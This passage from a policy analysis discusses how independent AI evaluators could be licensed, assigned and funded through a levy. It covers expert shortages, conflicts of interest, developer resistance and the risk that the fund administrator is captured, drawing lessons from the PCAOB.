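Every independence rule excludes some evaluators, and many of the few qualified ones have ties to developers. This shortage makes random assignment particularly difficult. Suppose ten IVOs have licences but only three know enough biology to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A random draw from all ten would pick an unsuitable IVO 70% of the time. Drawing from only those three avoids this, but if one is busy and another has a conflict of interest, only one is left and the choice is no longer random.

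Kalkar and colleagues would choose IVOs for their expertise and let several work together, with one responsible for the result. A consultancy with many testers could then hire a few biologists from elsewhere. This makes better use of scarce experts, though the committee would have to check every partner for conflicts of interest. The fund would also spend part of its money on training, shared methods and new entrants, which should ease the shortage in a few years, but not in the first year.

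Until then, strict rules could disqualify most of the experts, leaving evaluators who are independent but may be unable to find the faults that matter. A government could begin by excluding people with shares or job offers, who have the clearest conflicts, and lengthen cooling-off periods as more evaluators enter the field.

### Resistance to the levy and control of the fund

Developers will probably object less to the cost of a levy than to losing their choice of evaluator. The sum that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest suggests that funding evaluation is not the main difficulty for the largest companies. But an evaluator may see a developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer has a fair reason to want a say in who evaluates it. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body check each IVO's security and staff, and an IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and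 face legal penalties. These safeguards may not satisfy a developer whose evaluator recently worked for its main rival.

They also expect companies that merely use AI to pay into the fund eventually. This would spread the cost and make the fund less dependent on a few developers, but it would give many more companies a reason to lobby against it.

The fund administrator could itself become a source of pressure. If four developers each provide a quarter of an evaluator's work, offending one of them puts a quarter of its income at risk, whereas offending a single administrator that assigns all the work would put all of it at risk. An administrator that wanted to avoid disputes, or that answered to politicians who wanted American models to do well, could give more work to evaluators who seldom cause trouble, without altering any reports.

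Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance and withhold all findings from the administrator. The second safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the administrator could still read the public statement of each evaluation's overall result. The administrator would also be overseen by the licensing body, which sees the full findings and whose quality reviews influence who gets the next assignment.

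The PCAOB has had both kinds of trouble, although its income comes from a levy that companies can't refuse to pay. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from PCAOB staff who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. The board also answers to the SEC, which removed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president.

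Rotating work among qualified IVOs would limit an administrator's power to reward its favourites, but some jobs would go to less suitable IVOs. The administrator would still have to choose who does work that only one or two IVOs can do. It could publish every bid, the reason for each choice and each objection from a developer, so that outsiders could check whether IVOs got less work after writing harsh reports.
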